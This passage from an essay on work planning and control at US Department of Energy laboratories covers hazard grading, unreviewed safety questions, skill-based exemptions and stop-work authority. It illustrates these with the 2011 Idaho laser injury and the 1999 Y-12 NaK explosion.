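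The consequence rating is easier to assign to new work. In Fermilab's risk tables for toxic materials, a release is high-consequence for a worker in the building if the concentration would reach the level immediately dangerous to life or health. A researcher can often work out the concentration from the sizes of the gas cylinder and the room, without knowing how the experiment will turn out.

This suggests that bad guesses about probability matter most at Jefferson Lab when the consequence is medium. Every high-consequence hazard on the two worksheets has a code of 3 or 4, even if the probability is low, so a bad guess would not have removed the formal analysis. A medium-consequence hazard gets a 2 if the probability is low and a 3 if it is medium, so whether it gets a formal analysis depends on a choice between "low" and "medium" made by somebody who may never have seen the task done.

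Other laboratories also combine severity and likelihood. NIST (2020), the federal measurement institute, calls the result a relative hazard index. In some systems the result affects the controls as well as the paperwork. Fermilab's risk tables for one of its accelerators quote a DOE handbook under which events in the two higher risk ranks need added controls and events in the two lower ranks do not. If somebody underestimates an event's likelihood, a control it needs may never be added.

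In Jefferson Lab's 2008 flow chart, planners ask whether a task is "within scope of understanding or norm" before they assign a code. If it isn't, they should bring in specialists. This order makes sense because people can often tell that a task is unfamiliar even when they cannot estimate its risk, but it still relies on planners to admit that they are outside their experience.

Some uncertainty remains even after analysts measure an inventory. A new process might turn a solid into a fine powder, or heat a liquid that the analysts expected to stay cool, and more could then escape than was assumed in setting the threshold. An experiment can also create a hazardous material that was not in the storeroom. But analysts can write these assumptions down and test them one at a time, which is hard to do with a general impression that an accident is unlikely. Grading AI training runs by the amount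 of computation they use is appealing partly because that amount can also be measured beforehand.

### Unreviewed safety questions

A grade rests on assumptions, so there has to be a way to reopen it when one of them fails. In a Category 1, 2 or 3 facility, this is the unreviewed safety question process. An unreviewed safety question exists if a change or discovery could increase the likelihood or severity of an accident that analysts have already considered, or could create a type of accident they have not. One also exists if the safety analysis may be inadequate in some other way.

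Suppose chemists in a Category 3 laboratory dissolve radioactive samples, and the safety analysis assumes that the material stays in liquid. A technician opens a ventilation duct and finds dry powder. Powder gets into the air much more easily than liquid does, so the analysis may be wrong. The contractor then has to do the following:

1. Put the facility in a safe condition, or keep it in one. Here that might mean halting the dissolving work and closing off the duct.
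2. Notify the DOE.
3. Determine whether the powder raises an unreviewed safety question, and report the answer.
4. Evaluate the safety of the situation and send the evaluation to the DOE before lifting the restrictions.

If the answer is yes, the contractor needs DOE approval for any action that involves the question. It can submit a justification for continued operations to request approval for a temporary change to the safety basis, the approved analyses and limits under which the facility operates. The same rule applies when staff want to make a change themselves, such as using a more volatile solvent.

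This process suits research because nobody has to have predicted the powder. Staff only have to notice that what they found does not match the analysis, and the contractor must then show that the work is safe. But the process depends on an analysis specific enough for staff to notice a mismatch, just as vague work control documents make it hard to see when work has gone out of scope.

The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Safety Management* (2020), a revision of the rule that took effect that November, made the Department rely more heavily on the unreviewed safety question process. The Department stopped approving each facility's annual safety update and now approves significant changes as contractors propose them. Critics said this would make it harder for the Department to protect people, and that it would have to be able to assess the cumulative effect of changes. The Department replied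 that approving the changes directly was better than approving them again by rote, and that it could still order changes whenever it wanted. It agreed that the unreviewed safety question process now mattered more and said this was intentional.

It also removed a reduction in the "margin of safety" from the tests for an unreviewed safety question. Commenters pointed out that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates commercial reactors, had added other criteria when it made a similar change. The Department answered that the Commission does not use those criteria for facilities other than reactors. The worry about cumulative effects seems fair, because ten changes can each be too small to raise a question and still add up to a large change to the facility, and the Department promised only to look at whether more guidance would help.

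### The argument over under-grading

The first argument for grading scrutiny by hazard is that people's attention is limited. Reviewers who spend a week on a low-hazard storage room have a week less for the chemical processing line. The DOE considers "what if" questions enough for simple operations such as packaging waste, while complex chemical processing may need a systematic study of how each part could deviate from its design. The Department gave a similar reason for dropping the margin-of-safety test. In its experience, the test was vague and never uncovered a problem that the other tests had missed, and the effort of applying it could have made operations less safe overall. The 2019 review of six laboratories fits this argument, since research staff at three of them had largely stopped consulting their oversized work documents.

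The argument against grading is that it can make doing less look respectable. The best-documented examples are in *Review of DOE Nuclear Facility Hazard Categorization Standards* (2021) by the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body that advises the DOE on the safety of its defence nuclear sites. The Board's staff compared the 2018 standard with an alternative set of thresholds from the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the DOE that runs the weapons laboratories.

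Setting a Category 2 threshold requires assuming how quickly the lungs absorb the material, which depends on its chemical form. The 2018 standard uses the form that gives the highest dose. The Administration used an international default meant for cases where nobody has specific information about the material, but the DOE does have such information, and several of its facilities hold a uranium oxide for which the default is too lenient. The threshold for plutonium-239 rose from 67.6 to 162 curies. Across the four common substances that the staff compared, a building could hold about 2.4 to 3 times as much material and stay in Category 3, where contractors may write a simpler safety analysis. *Nuclear Facility Hazard Categorization*, an appendix to Sandia National Laboratories' safety manual, adopts the Administration's guidance.

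The Category 3 thresholds changed too, apparently because the original 1992 standard did not fully describe how they were calculated. Each threshold was based on a dose of 10 rem to the whole body or 100 rem to a single organ, whichever limit the substance reached first, but the standard described only the whole-body dose. Others later recalculated the thresholds using only that dose. For plutonium, the dose to bone is the tighter limit, so leaving it out made the threshold too high. The DOE had stated in 2018 that it was not changing the method, but the Board's staff concluded that it had.

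A wrong first grade is hard to correct because later checks depend on it. If the first screening puts a facility below Category 3, nobody carries out the final categorisation, and the unreviewed safety question process does not apply. Analysts may leave sealed radioactive sources and certain shipping containers out of the first count, on the assumption that they would survive an accident. If leaving them out puts the facility below Category 3, there is no final categorisation to test that assumption.

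Buildings that reach a low grade by the longer route have a similar problem. In the phosphorus example, the building fell below Category 3 because the material was in solution. If a researcher later uses it in a combustible form, the total goes back to 1.1. The Department of Energy recommends that contractors check whether such a downgrade is still valid after a change, but the Board's staff wanted this to be a requirement. It was one of ten places where they wanted "should" in the standard changed to "shall".

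At a liquid waste facility at Hanford, in Washington State, and a former radioactive liquid waste facility at Los Alamos, new information led people to question whether a grade below Category 3 was right. According to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, both cases took longer to resolve because the Department of Energy's standard had no clear guidance for that situation. The Board had complained about unclear parts of the standard as early as 2006. The Department issued extra guidance in 2007 but did not publish a full revision until 2018, and the Board's staff still found gaps in the revision.

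Supporters of grading have reasonable replies. DOE staff told the Board's staff that the Administration's thresholds were only for final categorisation and that contractors could adjust them. This is a weak defence, because the permitted adjustments cover how much material escapes but not its chemical form. A better reply is that a grade below Category 3 does not mean there is no analysis. EFCOG, a group of the DOE's contractors, describes a practice for such facilities in which the analysis becomes more rigorous as the potential consequences increase. The Board's staff also warned about what under-grading could cause but cited no accident that it had caused. They wanted contractors to keep grading, but to use one consistent standard and start from cautious assumptions.

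Their suggestion for sealed sources and shipping containers applies this idea. Contractors would count them in the first screening and exclude them only after showing that they would withstand every accident scenario. A contractor who skipped that analysis would get a higher category and more review.

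## Work that skilled people may do without a written plan

Many sites require no job-specific written instructions for the least hazardous jobs. A pipe fitter replacing a washer relies on training and experience, which maintenance departments call "skill of the craft". National laboratories have tried to extend the idea to scientists as "skill of the researcher", but with less success.

### The exemption in maintenance

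The exemption rests on the idea that a trade already has its own standards. A 1993 U.S. Department of Energy planning standard treats skill-of-the-craft work as normal industry practice, which usually needs no written steps or approved procedure in hand. Workers must still record their work on the job request, and may rely on their skill only for the job that the request covers.

Hanford, the former plutonium production site, published a guide to using the exemption. *Skill of the Craft* (Raaz, 1996) describes how supervisors there once handed each worker a ticket at the start of a shift and left them to find the parts, the tools and a way to do the job. Workers spent much of the day preparing and less of it working on the equipment. Hazards, smaller budgets and demands for documentation then pushed the site towards detailed work packages. Raaz complained that these had led to "over-regulation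 of craft performance" and that workers and supervisors got little credit for what they knew.

This argument is mainly about productivity. Raaz gives no evidence that workers ignored the longer instructions, although the 2019 review found that researchers at some laboratories later neglected theirs.

The guide recommends balancing written guidance, the worker's skill and supervision according to the risk and complexity of the job. It gives four examples:

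| Job | Risk | Complexity | Written guidance | Craft skill | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overhaul a compressor whose pipes may be radioactive inside | High | Complex | 75% | 5% | 20% |
| Overhaul the same compressor in a vehicle building | Low | Complex | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Repair a leaking valve that carries a carcinogenic chemical | High | Simple | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Repair the same valve in an irrigation system | Low | Simple | 5% | 70% | 25% |

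The percentages are rough, and it is not obvious how anyone would measure 33 per cent of a job, but the two valves illustrate the principle. For the irrigation valve, Raaz thinks a sheet of paper reading "Using appropriate safety precautions, replace or repair as necessary" may be enough. The chemical valve may take the same physical work, but it also needs a detailed procedure and someone qualified on that system. Whether skilled people may do a job without a detailed procedure therefore depends on what is in the pipe as well as on their skill.

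Two Hanford facilities used different methods to decide which jobs could be done without a written plan. K Basins listed fourteen types of activity, with a table of the hazards common to each. At PUREX, a team from the area could authorise the work, with software to match hazards to activities. A list is easier to check afterwards, but a team can take account of the conditions of a particular job.

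### Four tests for a job

Jefferson Lab's version covers scientists too. Lenzer (2008), in *Work Controls and Processes Procedure*, uses the term for tasks that experienced staff do, whatever their profession. Its requirements amount to four tests:

1. The job is routine, so the laboratory has already identified its hazards and its safety manual covers the protective measures.
2. The hazard is low, which means a risk code below 2.
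3. The people doing the job are experienced and have the right training.
4. Nothing about the job is new. If an unforeseen hazard appears, the workers must re-evaluate the scope.

Staff must still think through the hazards of a job that qualifies, but they don't have to write the analysis down. At the briefing before they start, they should also consider the worst thing that could go wrong.

Suppose these rules applied to the chemist who makes porous powders. After each carbon dioxide test, her student heats the tube under vacuum to drive off the gas so the group can reuse the powder. He has done this thirty times and is trained on the oven and the pump. About a tenth of a litre of carbon dioxide escapes into a ventilated room. The task passes all four tests, and a written plan for it would add very little.

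A week after the hydrogen sulphide tests, the same student has another tube of the same powder to treat in the same way, with the same oven and pump. But if the gram of powder has taken up a fifth of its weight in hydrogen sulphide, heating it will release about 140 millilitres of the gas, enough to bring a cubic metre of air above 100 parts per million, the concentration that U.S. health authorities treat as immediately dangerous to life. The task now fails the fourth test, and therefore the second.

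The student could easily miss this, because he would answer yes to every question unless he knew what had been in the tube. The approved plan for the hydrogen sulphide test may have ended with the measurements. The fourth test is the hardest to apply because the new condition may come from somebody else's work.

The third test is also less reliable for researchers than for tradespeople. Hanford's training programme assumed that craft workers already had their trade skills when they were hired. A chemist's doctorate is good evidence that she understands reactions, but little evidence that she can use a lathe or move a gas cylinder safely.

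### Three reviews

In three successive reviews, federal reviewers have criticised how sites use the exemption. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Lessons Learned From Targeted Reviews of Activity-Level Work Planning and Control* (2016) covered six sites, four of them in the nuclear weapons programme. According to Exchange Monitor, a trade publication, the reviewers found people relying on skill to control hazards that their qualifications did not cover. One site had a machine shop with saws and grinders but no required training and no operating manuals. Elsewhere, researchers used a hazardous chemical properly but had not considered what to do if they spilled it while carrying it across the laboratory.

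The 2016 reviewers also found that most work at the Department's sites caused fewer and generally less severe injuries than work in private industry. At the defence laboratories, however, injury rates were about the same as in private research or, in a few cases, higher. The reviewers suggested that "overreliance on skill of the researcher" might be the reason. Another possible reason is that defence laboratories do more dangerous work than private ones.

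In its 2019 review, the U.S. Department of Energy found that five of six laboratories had no effective process for low-hazard work by skilled research staff. Such a process defines the scope, hazards and controls with minimal paperwork. Without one, a laboratory must either write a full work document for a trivial task or do the task with no real check. The assessors saw several low-hazard jobs in which workers did not know about the exposure hazards, such as welding fumes, or the controls they were supposed to use.

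Maintenance had a similar weakness. Two of the three laboratories the assessors examined screened jobs to separate skill-of-the-craft work from the rest, but the screening was not rigorous and left "a wide latitude" in what counted. Work could therefore go ahead without a hazard review or the right controls. The 2016 review had raised a similar concern about the limits of skill-of-the-craft work.

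The U.S. Department of Energy reviewed the exemption again between 2020 and 2022 and found problems at five of seven sites, compared with five of six in the earlier review. The two figures don't show a trend, because the later group included several clean-up sites. The exemption was generally well defined for trades such as carpentry and pipe fitting, but none of the three research laboratories had fully succeeded in applying it to research. The Department repeated its 2019 advice to develop a programme designed for research.

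Oak Ridge is stricter. It has adopted the principle from Battelle's booklet that "hazards are identified and evaluated for every task, every time" for both research and maintenance. But the safety professional who reviews a research group's broad summary does not see each task under it, so Oak Ridge still relies on the researcher's skill. It does require the researcher to write something down.

The U.S. Department of Energy's recommendations fall between Oak Ridge's rule and a plain exemption. The Department wants laboratories to define clearly which jobs count as skilled work, and to give even these some hazard analysis and a briefing. Lawrence Livermore reduces the effort by having its safety staff approve an analysis of a common task once. Planners can then insert it into any work document, changing it if necessary. The Department called this a best practice and advised other sites to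 study Livermore's system. As with the student's tube, the difficulty is noticing when the standard analysis no longer fits.

### A burned hand in Idaho

A work document can also depend implicitly on skill. On 30 August 2011, a technician at Idaho National Laboratory put his left hand into an invisible laser beam and suffered second-degree burns to two fingers. He was maintaining an industrial laser of Class 4, the most hazardous class, at a plant that makes armour for the U.S. Army.

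The job had a written work order. *Lessons Learned from a Laser Injury Event* (Staley and Butler, 2013) reports that the plant had updated it about two months earlier, and that an engineer, a maintenance supervisor, a safety engineer and the laser safety officer had approved it. About two weeks before the accident, technicians had done nearly identical work on a similar laser without trouble.

Inside the machine, a generator produces the beam, and a set of mirrors directs it to a shutter. When the shutter opens, the beam passes to a second set of mirrors outside. Two companies built the two halves, and each trained the technicians only on its own half. The control system had a different program for aligning each set of mirrors:

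- "Resonator Service", for the inside mirrors, fires the beam only for the moment of a test shot. Between shots the machine is in "simmer" mode, with the power on but no beam reaching the mirrors.
- "Mirror Alignment", for the outside mirrors, keeps the beam running as far as the closed shutter. A test shot consists of opening the shutter briefly.

The three technicians were working on the inside mirrors but used "Mirror Alignment", which they knew better. They believed the laser was in simmer mode. The console showed 2,500 watts and "beam on", and a bright glow was visible through a window in the generator, but they took "beam on" to mean "simmer". One of them reached in to place a paper target, and all three saw a flash.

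People other than these three may have had the same misunderstanding. Idaho National Laboratory's *Unexpected equipment status leads to contact with a Class IV laser beam* (2011), the first official report, recorded that the laser was in the proper mode and that nobody yet knew why the beam was on.

Two simple precautions would probably have prevented the burn. The manufacturer's procedure began with switching off the high voltage before reaching in, and its training encouraged people to test the beam path first with thermal paper, which marks when a beam hits it. The work order included neither. Idaho's policy called for a full lockout, in which workers isolate the power and lock it off, and the manufacturer's procedure did not meet that stricter standard. But some alignment work needs the power available to keep the mirrors at a steady temperature. The technicians and the safety engineer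 discussed this conflict at length but did not agree, so the planners left out the manufacturer's procedure. The technicians then did the alignment from memory and forgot to switch off the high voltage.

The reviewers could not make up for the gap because they depended on the technicians to tell them what the job involved. Staley and Butler concluded that the plant had relied too much on the technicians' skill and that the safety staff had not followed up on whether the controls worked. The paper's descriptions of the safety engineer and the laser safety officer closely match the two writers' biographies, so they were probably criticising their own review.

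Odom's *Los Alamos Laser Eye Injury Investigation* describes a similar accident in a research laboratory. A student suffered a serious retinal injury while looking at particles in a target chamber. The principal investigator was lighting the particles with the laser's flash lamp and believed that the Q-switch, which releases the laser's energy in short, intense pulses, was off.

### When expert judgement deserves trust

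Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied how fire commanders and other experienced people make good decisions quickly, set out to find where they disagreed and found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they argued that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that visible signs reliably indicate what will happen, and the expert must have had a good chance to learn those signs through long practice with quick, clear feedback. They did not think an expert's confidence was good evidence of being right.

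Replacing a valve meets both conditions fairly well, at least for the repair itself. Valves of one type behave alike, and a bad repair leaks the same day. Feedback on safety is much poorer, because a dangerous method usually does no harm. The U.S. Department of Energy counted 31 laser incident reports across all its sites between January 2005 and early September 2011, fewer than five a year. A technician who never checks the beam path could easily go a whole career without learning that this is a mistake. Harm from welding fumes may take years to appear, so welders may never connect it with a particular day's work.

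At Idaho, earlier jobs had wrongly taught the technicians that the beam was off until somebody fired it. When they worked on the inside mirrors, "Resonator Service" had left no beam between shots, and when they worked on the outside mirrors, the shutter had kept the beam away from them. The belief proved false only when they used the program from one job with the other set of mirrors. The investigation still judged the plant's feedback adequate, partly because the same task had gone well a few weeks before. This seems too generous after a single uneventful job.

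Experimental work meets the conditions only in part. Weighing, pipetting and running a vacuum pump are regular activities, and a researcher who does them every week gets plenty of practice. But the experiment as a whole may be the first of its kind, in which case nobody has had feedback on it. Kahneman and Klein noted that professionals can be expert in some of their tasks but not others, and may not notice where their expertise ends. "Skill of the researcher" therefore makes more sense as a list of particular tasks than as a judgement about a person. The U.S. Department of Energy recommended such a list in 2019, along with screening tasks by their complexity, possible consequences and frequency.

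Defenders of expert judgement can reply that experts often notice problems that written plans miss, as the 2019 assessors accepted. The technicians in the Idaho case had noticed such a problem, because they saw that the lockout policy did not fit the alignment work. The result might have been different if the discussion had ended in an agreed procedure. Staley and Butler wrote that education in safety and engineering is no substitute for hands-on knowledge.

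But this is a better argument for involving experts in planning, and for listening when they object, than for letting them work without a plan. A mistaken objection usually loses the laboratory some time, but somebody may get hurt if an expert wrongly says that a job is fine. The same three technicians who had spotted the flaw in the plan also read "beam on" and thought it was safe to reach in. After the accident, the plant required technicians to test the beam path with thermal paper before reaching into it, however sure they were that the beam was off.

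## Stop-work authority and the duty to stop

DOE contractor employees have a legal right to stop dangerous work, so any of the three Idaho technicians could have stopped the job before one of them reached into the laser. They saw no reason to, because they believed the beam was off.

### The right in the rule's own terms

The right comes from the DOE's worker safety rule, 10 CFR 851. The text in eCFR's *Worker Safety and Health Program* (2006), the online edition of the federal regulations, gives workers two related rights, both "without reprisal":

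- **Declining a task.** Workers may refuse a task if they reasonably believe that it poses "an imminent risk of death or serious physical harm" to them. They must also reasonably believe that there is too little time to fix the problem through the normal channels.
- **Stopping work.** Workers may stop work when they discover employee exposures to "imminently dangerous conditions or other serious hazards". They must do so "in a justifiable and responsible manner", following the procedures in their employer's approved safety programme.

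The right to stop is broader than the right to decline, since it covers dangers to other people and has no time condition. But the same rule's requirements for contractors' procedures apply the time condition to both stopping and declining. A contractor could therefore write procedures that cover only urgent stops.

Few workers are likely to read the rule itself. The Department of Energy's *Job safety and health* (2024), the poster that contractors must display, describes the right to stop work as covering only "imminently dangerous conditions". Workers who rely on the poster might not realise that the right also covers a serious hazard that acts slowly, such as a harmful vapour.

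The rule also defines a "worker" as an employee of a DOE contractor or subcontractor, so a visiting student on a university's payroll may not count. It leaves out radiological hazards to the extent that other DOE rules regulate them. Laboratories can go further than the rule. The South Dakota Science and Technology Authority's *Work Planning and Control Standard* (2026), which covers the Sanford Underground Research Facility, gives everyone the right and the responsibility not to do work that they feel poses undue risk to people or the environment.

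In January 2026 the Department of Energy proposed loosening the rule for contractors under its Office of Nuclear Energy, including the operator of Idaho National Laboratory (*Worker Safety and Health Requirements To Support Reform of Nuclear Reactor Testing*, 2026). These contractors would no longer need the Department to approve their safety programmes. The Department argued that less paperwork would leave more attention for activities that matter to safety. Officials also sought an exemption to apply the changes before the rule was final, according to memos in the Department's *Approval of a permanent variance from certain requirements in Title 10 CFR* (2026).

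The proposal would keep workers' rights to decline and to stop work. But workers would still have to follow the procedures in an "approved" programme when they stop work, and it is unclear what that would mean if programmes did not need approval. As of 13 July 2026, the rule did not include the proposed wording.

### A right, a hold point and a duty

Stop-work authority is one of three mechanisms that can halt a job:

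| Mechanism | What triggers it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Stop-work authority | Somebody thinks the work is dangerous | Any worker |
| Hold point | The job reaches a step marked in the plan | The person named to make the check |
| Duty to stop | The work no longer matches the plan | Nobody has a choice, but somebody must notice |

Suppose the chemist's group is about to test its powder with hydrogen sulphide. She could write a hold point into the plan, so that the student may not open the cylinder until the postdoctoral researcher has checked the tubing for leaks and signed. If the postdoctoral researcher forgets, the test doesn't start, whereas under stop-work authority the test continues unless somebody speaks up. A hold point is therefore the stronger protection, provided that the planner knows which step needs one.

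*The intersection of HPI and Work Planning and Control* (Petrowski, Warga and colleagues, 2022), a collection of good practice from DOE contractors, recommends that planners look for critical steps, those that must go right. For each one, planners ask how somebody could make a mistake, what the worst result would be and what defences the job needs. The paper also warns against putting several actions into one step, because workers tend to do them together.

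Signatures can become a formality, however, and a hold point signed that way no longer stops the work. Petrowski and colleagues list habits to avoid, such as signing for a step before finishing it, or initialling one box and drawing a line down through the rest.

The duty to stop doesn't require anyone to think the work is dangerous. At Sanford, work must stop immediately if:

1. the scope of the work changes
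2. the conditions change
3. somebody identifies a new hazard
4. the controls prove inadequate or ineffective.

A duty to stop when conditions change suits research because a surprising result is easier to recognise than a dangerous one. If a chemist's tube becomes too hot to touch, she may not know whether it is dangerous, but she can tell that conditions have changed. The duty also means that a junior person does not have to win an argument about risk before stopping. But it depends on a plan specific enough to compare with what is happening.

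### Restarting the job

Under the Sanford standard, a team that stops work returns to the hazard analysis and reviews the change with everyone it affects. If the written analysis needs revising, managers send the new version to the safety department for review, and the workers read and sign it before starting. The team then holds a briefing on the hazards, the controls and how the job will proceed. For high-risk work, everyone at the briefing must sign a form before the job can start.

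In some organisations, the people who will do the work help decide when it restarts, after safety staff have reviewed the changes. Others give the decision to one person. *Stopping Unsafe Work Last Line of Defense* (Maurer, 2015) describes programmes in which a designated person restarts the work and tells those affected what has changed. One person decides faster, and everyone knows whom to ask, but that person may also have a deadline to meet.

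An unexpected hazard can also mean that a job needs a more formal analysis. Sanford requires a written analysis for a task with one high-risk hazard or two or more of the low-risk hazards it lists. A job with one low-risk hazard may need only a conversation beforehand, but if the workers stop because they find a second, they need a written analysis before they continue. In an emergency, they may depart from the plan after analysing the hazards aloud together, but they must write the analysis down afterwards.

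For Berkeley Lab's most hazardous work, if the activity lead makes any change to a plan after the safety specialists have agreed to it, the plan goes back to the drafting stage. This safeguard keeps the lead from having managers approve a version the specialists have not agreed to.

None of this guarantees that the team will analyse the right thing. A sensible re-analysis would ask what caused the surprise before deciding how to control it. If the tube gets hot, for example, the team may simply add a thermometer and carry on without finding out why. The powder could be absorbing far more gas than expected or reacting with the gas, which call for different controls.

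### Why people carry on

Signs of danger are often ambiguous, and people look to each other to interpret them. In 1968 Bibb Latané and John Darley published an experiment in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room through a vent. Of 24 students who were alone, 18 reported the smoke. When a student sat with two people the experimenters had told to ignore it, one in ten did. When three ordinary participants sat together, someone reported the smoke in only three of eight groups.

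These were strangers in a waiting room, and colleagues at work may behave differently. But something similar could have happened at Idaho, where all three technicians could see "beam on" and each could see that the other two were not worried.

People also hesitate to intervene when the other person has more experience or when they themselves know little about the task, according to ISHN, a trade magazine for safety managers. In a laboratory both are often true, because the person running an experiment may be the only one who understands it. Maurer's article gives similar reasons, including being new to a crew and hearing that "this is how we've always done it". Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* mentions a survey in which many employees feared retaliation if they stopped a job. The rule forbids reprisals, but it cannot prevent a supervisor from privately thinking less of an employee who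 stops work.

Much of this comes from the experience of safety professionals rather than from measurement. *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (Weber, MacGregor and colleagues, 2018) studied the question more systematically, using focus groups. Participants worried about how others would respond, their own credibility and their job security. They also disagreed about what was unsafe. The paper concluded that stopping depends on these circumstances as well as on a person's willingness. It also found that written procedures and stop-work policies helped, because workers could point to them as the reason for stopping.

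Focus groups show what people say about stopping, which may differ from what they do. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) is based on direct observation. During a three-month study of a water company, Havinga rode with six repair crews, ten operators in all, and recorded every case in which a crew left a job unfinished or considered doing so, whether or not danger was the reason.

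On more than half the days he observed, a crew stopped at least one job. Lone operators handed over all or part of almost half their jobs. Nobody treated this as a brave decision. The crew or operator told the dispatcher that the job needed a bigger crew, different tools, or more time than was left in the shift, and another crew took it on.

The company's safety checklists had much less effect. Crews were supposed to cancel a job if they could not meet every item, yet all but one crew said at least one item on that day's checklists was impossible to meet. Some ticked the impossible items anyway, and others left them blank or put a cross. They saw no point in stopping, since the next crew would face the same item with the same tools.

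Havinga saw a checklist rule lead to a stop only once, when a job turned out to be inside a railway corridor, where the crew needed a rail observer. The operator called off the job without opening the checklist because he already knew the rule. Stopping also solved the problem, since the company could book an observer and send a crew back.

The study covers one company and did not measure accidents, so it cannot show that easy handovers prevent injuries. But it suggests why researchers might not use their right to stop work. If a chemist stops, there is no better-equipped crew to take over, and the experiment may not get done.

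Schedule pressure had a similar effect at the water company. Crews were more reluctant to stop when customers had no water, or when the job was urgent and no other crew was free. They also disliked leaving once they had dug a hole, partly because an open hole is dangerous to the public. Work is harder to stop once it has started, sometimes for good reasons. A half-finished experiment may also be hazardous to leave, for example if a tube is full of toxic gas and nobody is sure how to empty it. Workers at Idaho National Laboratory and at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, kept working after something unexpected happened, and accidents followed.

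Employers often respond with assertiveness training or a signed promise to stop unsafe work. Havinga and colleagues are sceptical of both. They cite research in which training made people more willing to challenge their superiors during exercises, but report that the wider training programmes in aviation have not been shown to improve safety. A promise to stop can also make it easier to blame the worker after an accident. They recommend giving workers another way to complete the job, one that the workers can arrange themselves.

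### How departures become normal

People may also carry on because they have done so before and nothing happened. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle accident that killed seven astronauts in January 1986. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber rings meant to seal a joint in a booster rocket. The engineers had not expected gas to damage the rings, but they found damage after the second shuttle flight and again after later ones. Each time they analysed it and found reasons to think the seal would hold. As the shuttle kept coming back safely, they came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan argued that the people involved were mostly following NASA's rules.

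Twenty-four flights had ended safely before the accident, but a run of successes is weaker evidence than it feels. If a method fails one time in fifty, the chance of getting through 24 trials without a failure is

$$0.98^{24} \approx 0.62$$

so most teams using it would see no failure at all. The two quiet years with the open vessel of molten salt proved just as little.

### A limit fixed in advance

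On the evening before the Challenger launch, the forecast was unusually cold, and engineers at the company that made the boosters recommended not launching with the seals below 53°F, the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. A NASA manager objected that the eve of a launch was a bad time to invent new launch criteria. The company's managers withdrew the recommendation, and the shuttle took off the next morning.

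If the limit had been in the launch rules for years, somebody would have had to argue for an exception, and the engineers would not have had to prove that a launch was dangerous. This is the main advantage of deciding beforehand. People choose the limit when no launch or exciting result depends on it, and afterwards they only have to compare it with a measurement. One grant for bat coronavirus research had such a limit, requiring scientists to stop if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as its parent.

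A fixed limit is harder to argue away, but exceptions to it can become routine, just as the seal damage did on the shuttle. In 1985 NASA placed a formal constraint on shuttle launches because of the damaged seals, and a manager waived it for every flight up to the accident.

Limits cover only the hazards their authors foresaw. A chemist might decide that a student must stop if the tube goes above 40°C. That would protect him from the heat, but not from a cracked tube that leaks hydrogen sulphide at room temperature. He might even assume that a cool tube is safe. To respond to the leak, he needs a duty to stop when conditions change, or the confidence to stop when something smells wrong. Smell is an unreliable warning, though, because hydrogen sulphide dulls the sense of smell at dangerous concentrations.

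The railway rule at the water company was probably easier to obey because the operator knew it by heart, could tell at once that it applied, and knew what would happen to the job next. The chemist could make the 40°C limit easier to obey by writing next to it how to make the tube safe and which carbon dioxide tests the student can run instead that afternoon.

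## Two accidents in which work continued after a surprise

The accidents at Y-12 in December 1999 and at Idaho National Laboratory in November 2011 each started with something the plan did not cover, but the harm came later, from how people responded. The people at Y-12 had a week to find out what they were dealing with, while those in Idaho had no time limit and took about 25 minutes.

### A coolant spill at Y-12

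Y-12 had a furnace for casting depleted uranium. A liquid alloy of sodium and potassium, called NaK, cooled the crucible that held the molten metal. NaK reacts with water and air.

On 1 December 1999, workers were changing the crucible. The plant had last done this in 1993, and the workers were using a new procedure, according to *DOE Plans to Improve Safety Management at Y-12 Plant* in the trade magazine EHS Today. When they took a hose off the crucible, several gallons of NaK sprayed into the furnace, so the job was no longer just a crucible change.

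Several days later, workers noticed that the deposits in the furnace looked unusual, and they sprayed mineral oil on them to limit oxidation. This wasn't a foolish idea, since chemists store sodium and potassium under oil for the same reason. But it only makes sense if the deposits are still metal, and by then some of the potassium had probably reacted with the air to form potassium superoxide:

$$\mathrm{K + O_2 \rightarrow KO_2}$$

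Oil normally needs air to burn, but superoxide can supply the oxygen itself, so a mixture of the two can react very quickly. The oil may have made the contaminated furnace explosive.

On 8 December, workers began to break up the residue with metal probes so they could remove it, and it exploded. The explosion injured 11 people and put three in hospital, one with third-degree burns on 17 per cent of his body. The workers did not have suitable protective equipment, which made the injuries worse.

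The workers evidently knew that NaK reacts with air, because that was why they used the oil, but they didn't understand what the reaction leaves behind. The DOE's investigators named poor understanding of NaK and its reactive by-products as one of the root causes.

The missing information was not obscure. Two days after the explosion, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (1999) noted in a weekly site report that NaK can form potassium superoxide, which may decompose violently, particularly on contact with hydrocarbons such as mineral oil. The Board's staff added that nobody yet knew the exact cause. The right reaction is easier to identify after an explosion, but a chemist asked beforehand what happens to NaK after several days in air would probably have given much the same answer.

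David Michaels, then the DOE's assistant secretary for environment, safety and health, criticised managers and workers for failing "to obtain the information or expertise needed" for the unexpected conditions. The DOE later proposed a fine of $1,045,000 against the contractor, Lockheed Martin Energy Systems, for this and other violations. The fine would have been the largest since the nuclear safety enforcement programme began in 1994 (EHS Today's *DOE Fines Contractor for Nuclear Safety Violations* (2000)).

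Removing the residue should have been a new job with its own hazard analysis, because the material in the furnace on 8 December was no longer the coolant that had sprayed out on 1 December. It probably didn't feel like a new job, since the furnace was the same and the source of the mess was known. NaK and mineral oil were both familiar, like the chemist's methanol and drying oven, and the danger came from combining them. Someone who had to write "remove week-old NaK and mineral oil" as a scope of work might at least have wondered what the two do together.

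Ten months later, there was an unexpected leak at the same furnace. Gubanc and Moyle (2000) reported in *Activity Report for Week Ending October 20, 2000* that workers cleaning up the building released a little NaK while closing a valve. It reacted energetically with caustic solution that had been in the bottom of the furnace since the accident. This time the workers had the right protective equipment, and they evacuated without injuries.

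### What the planners in Idaho assumed

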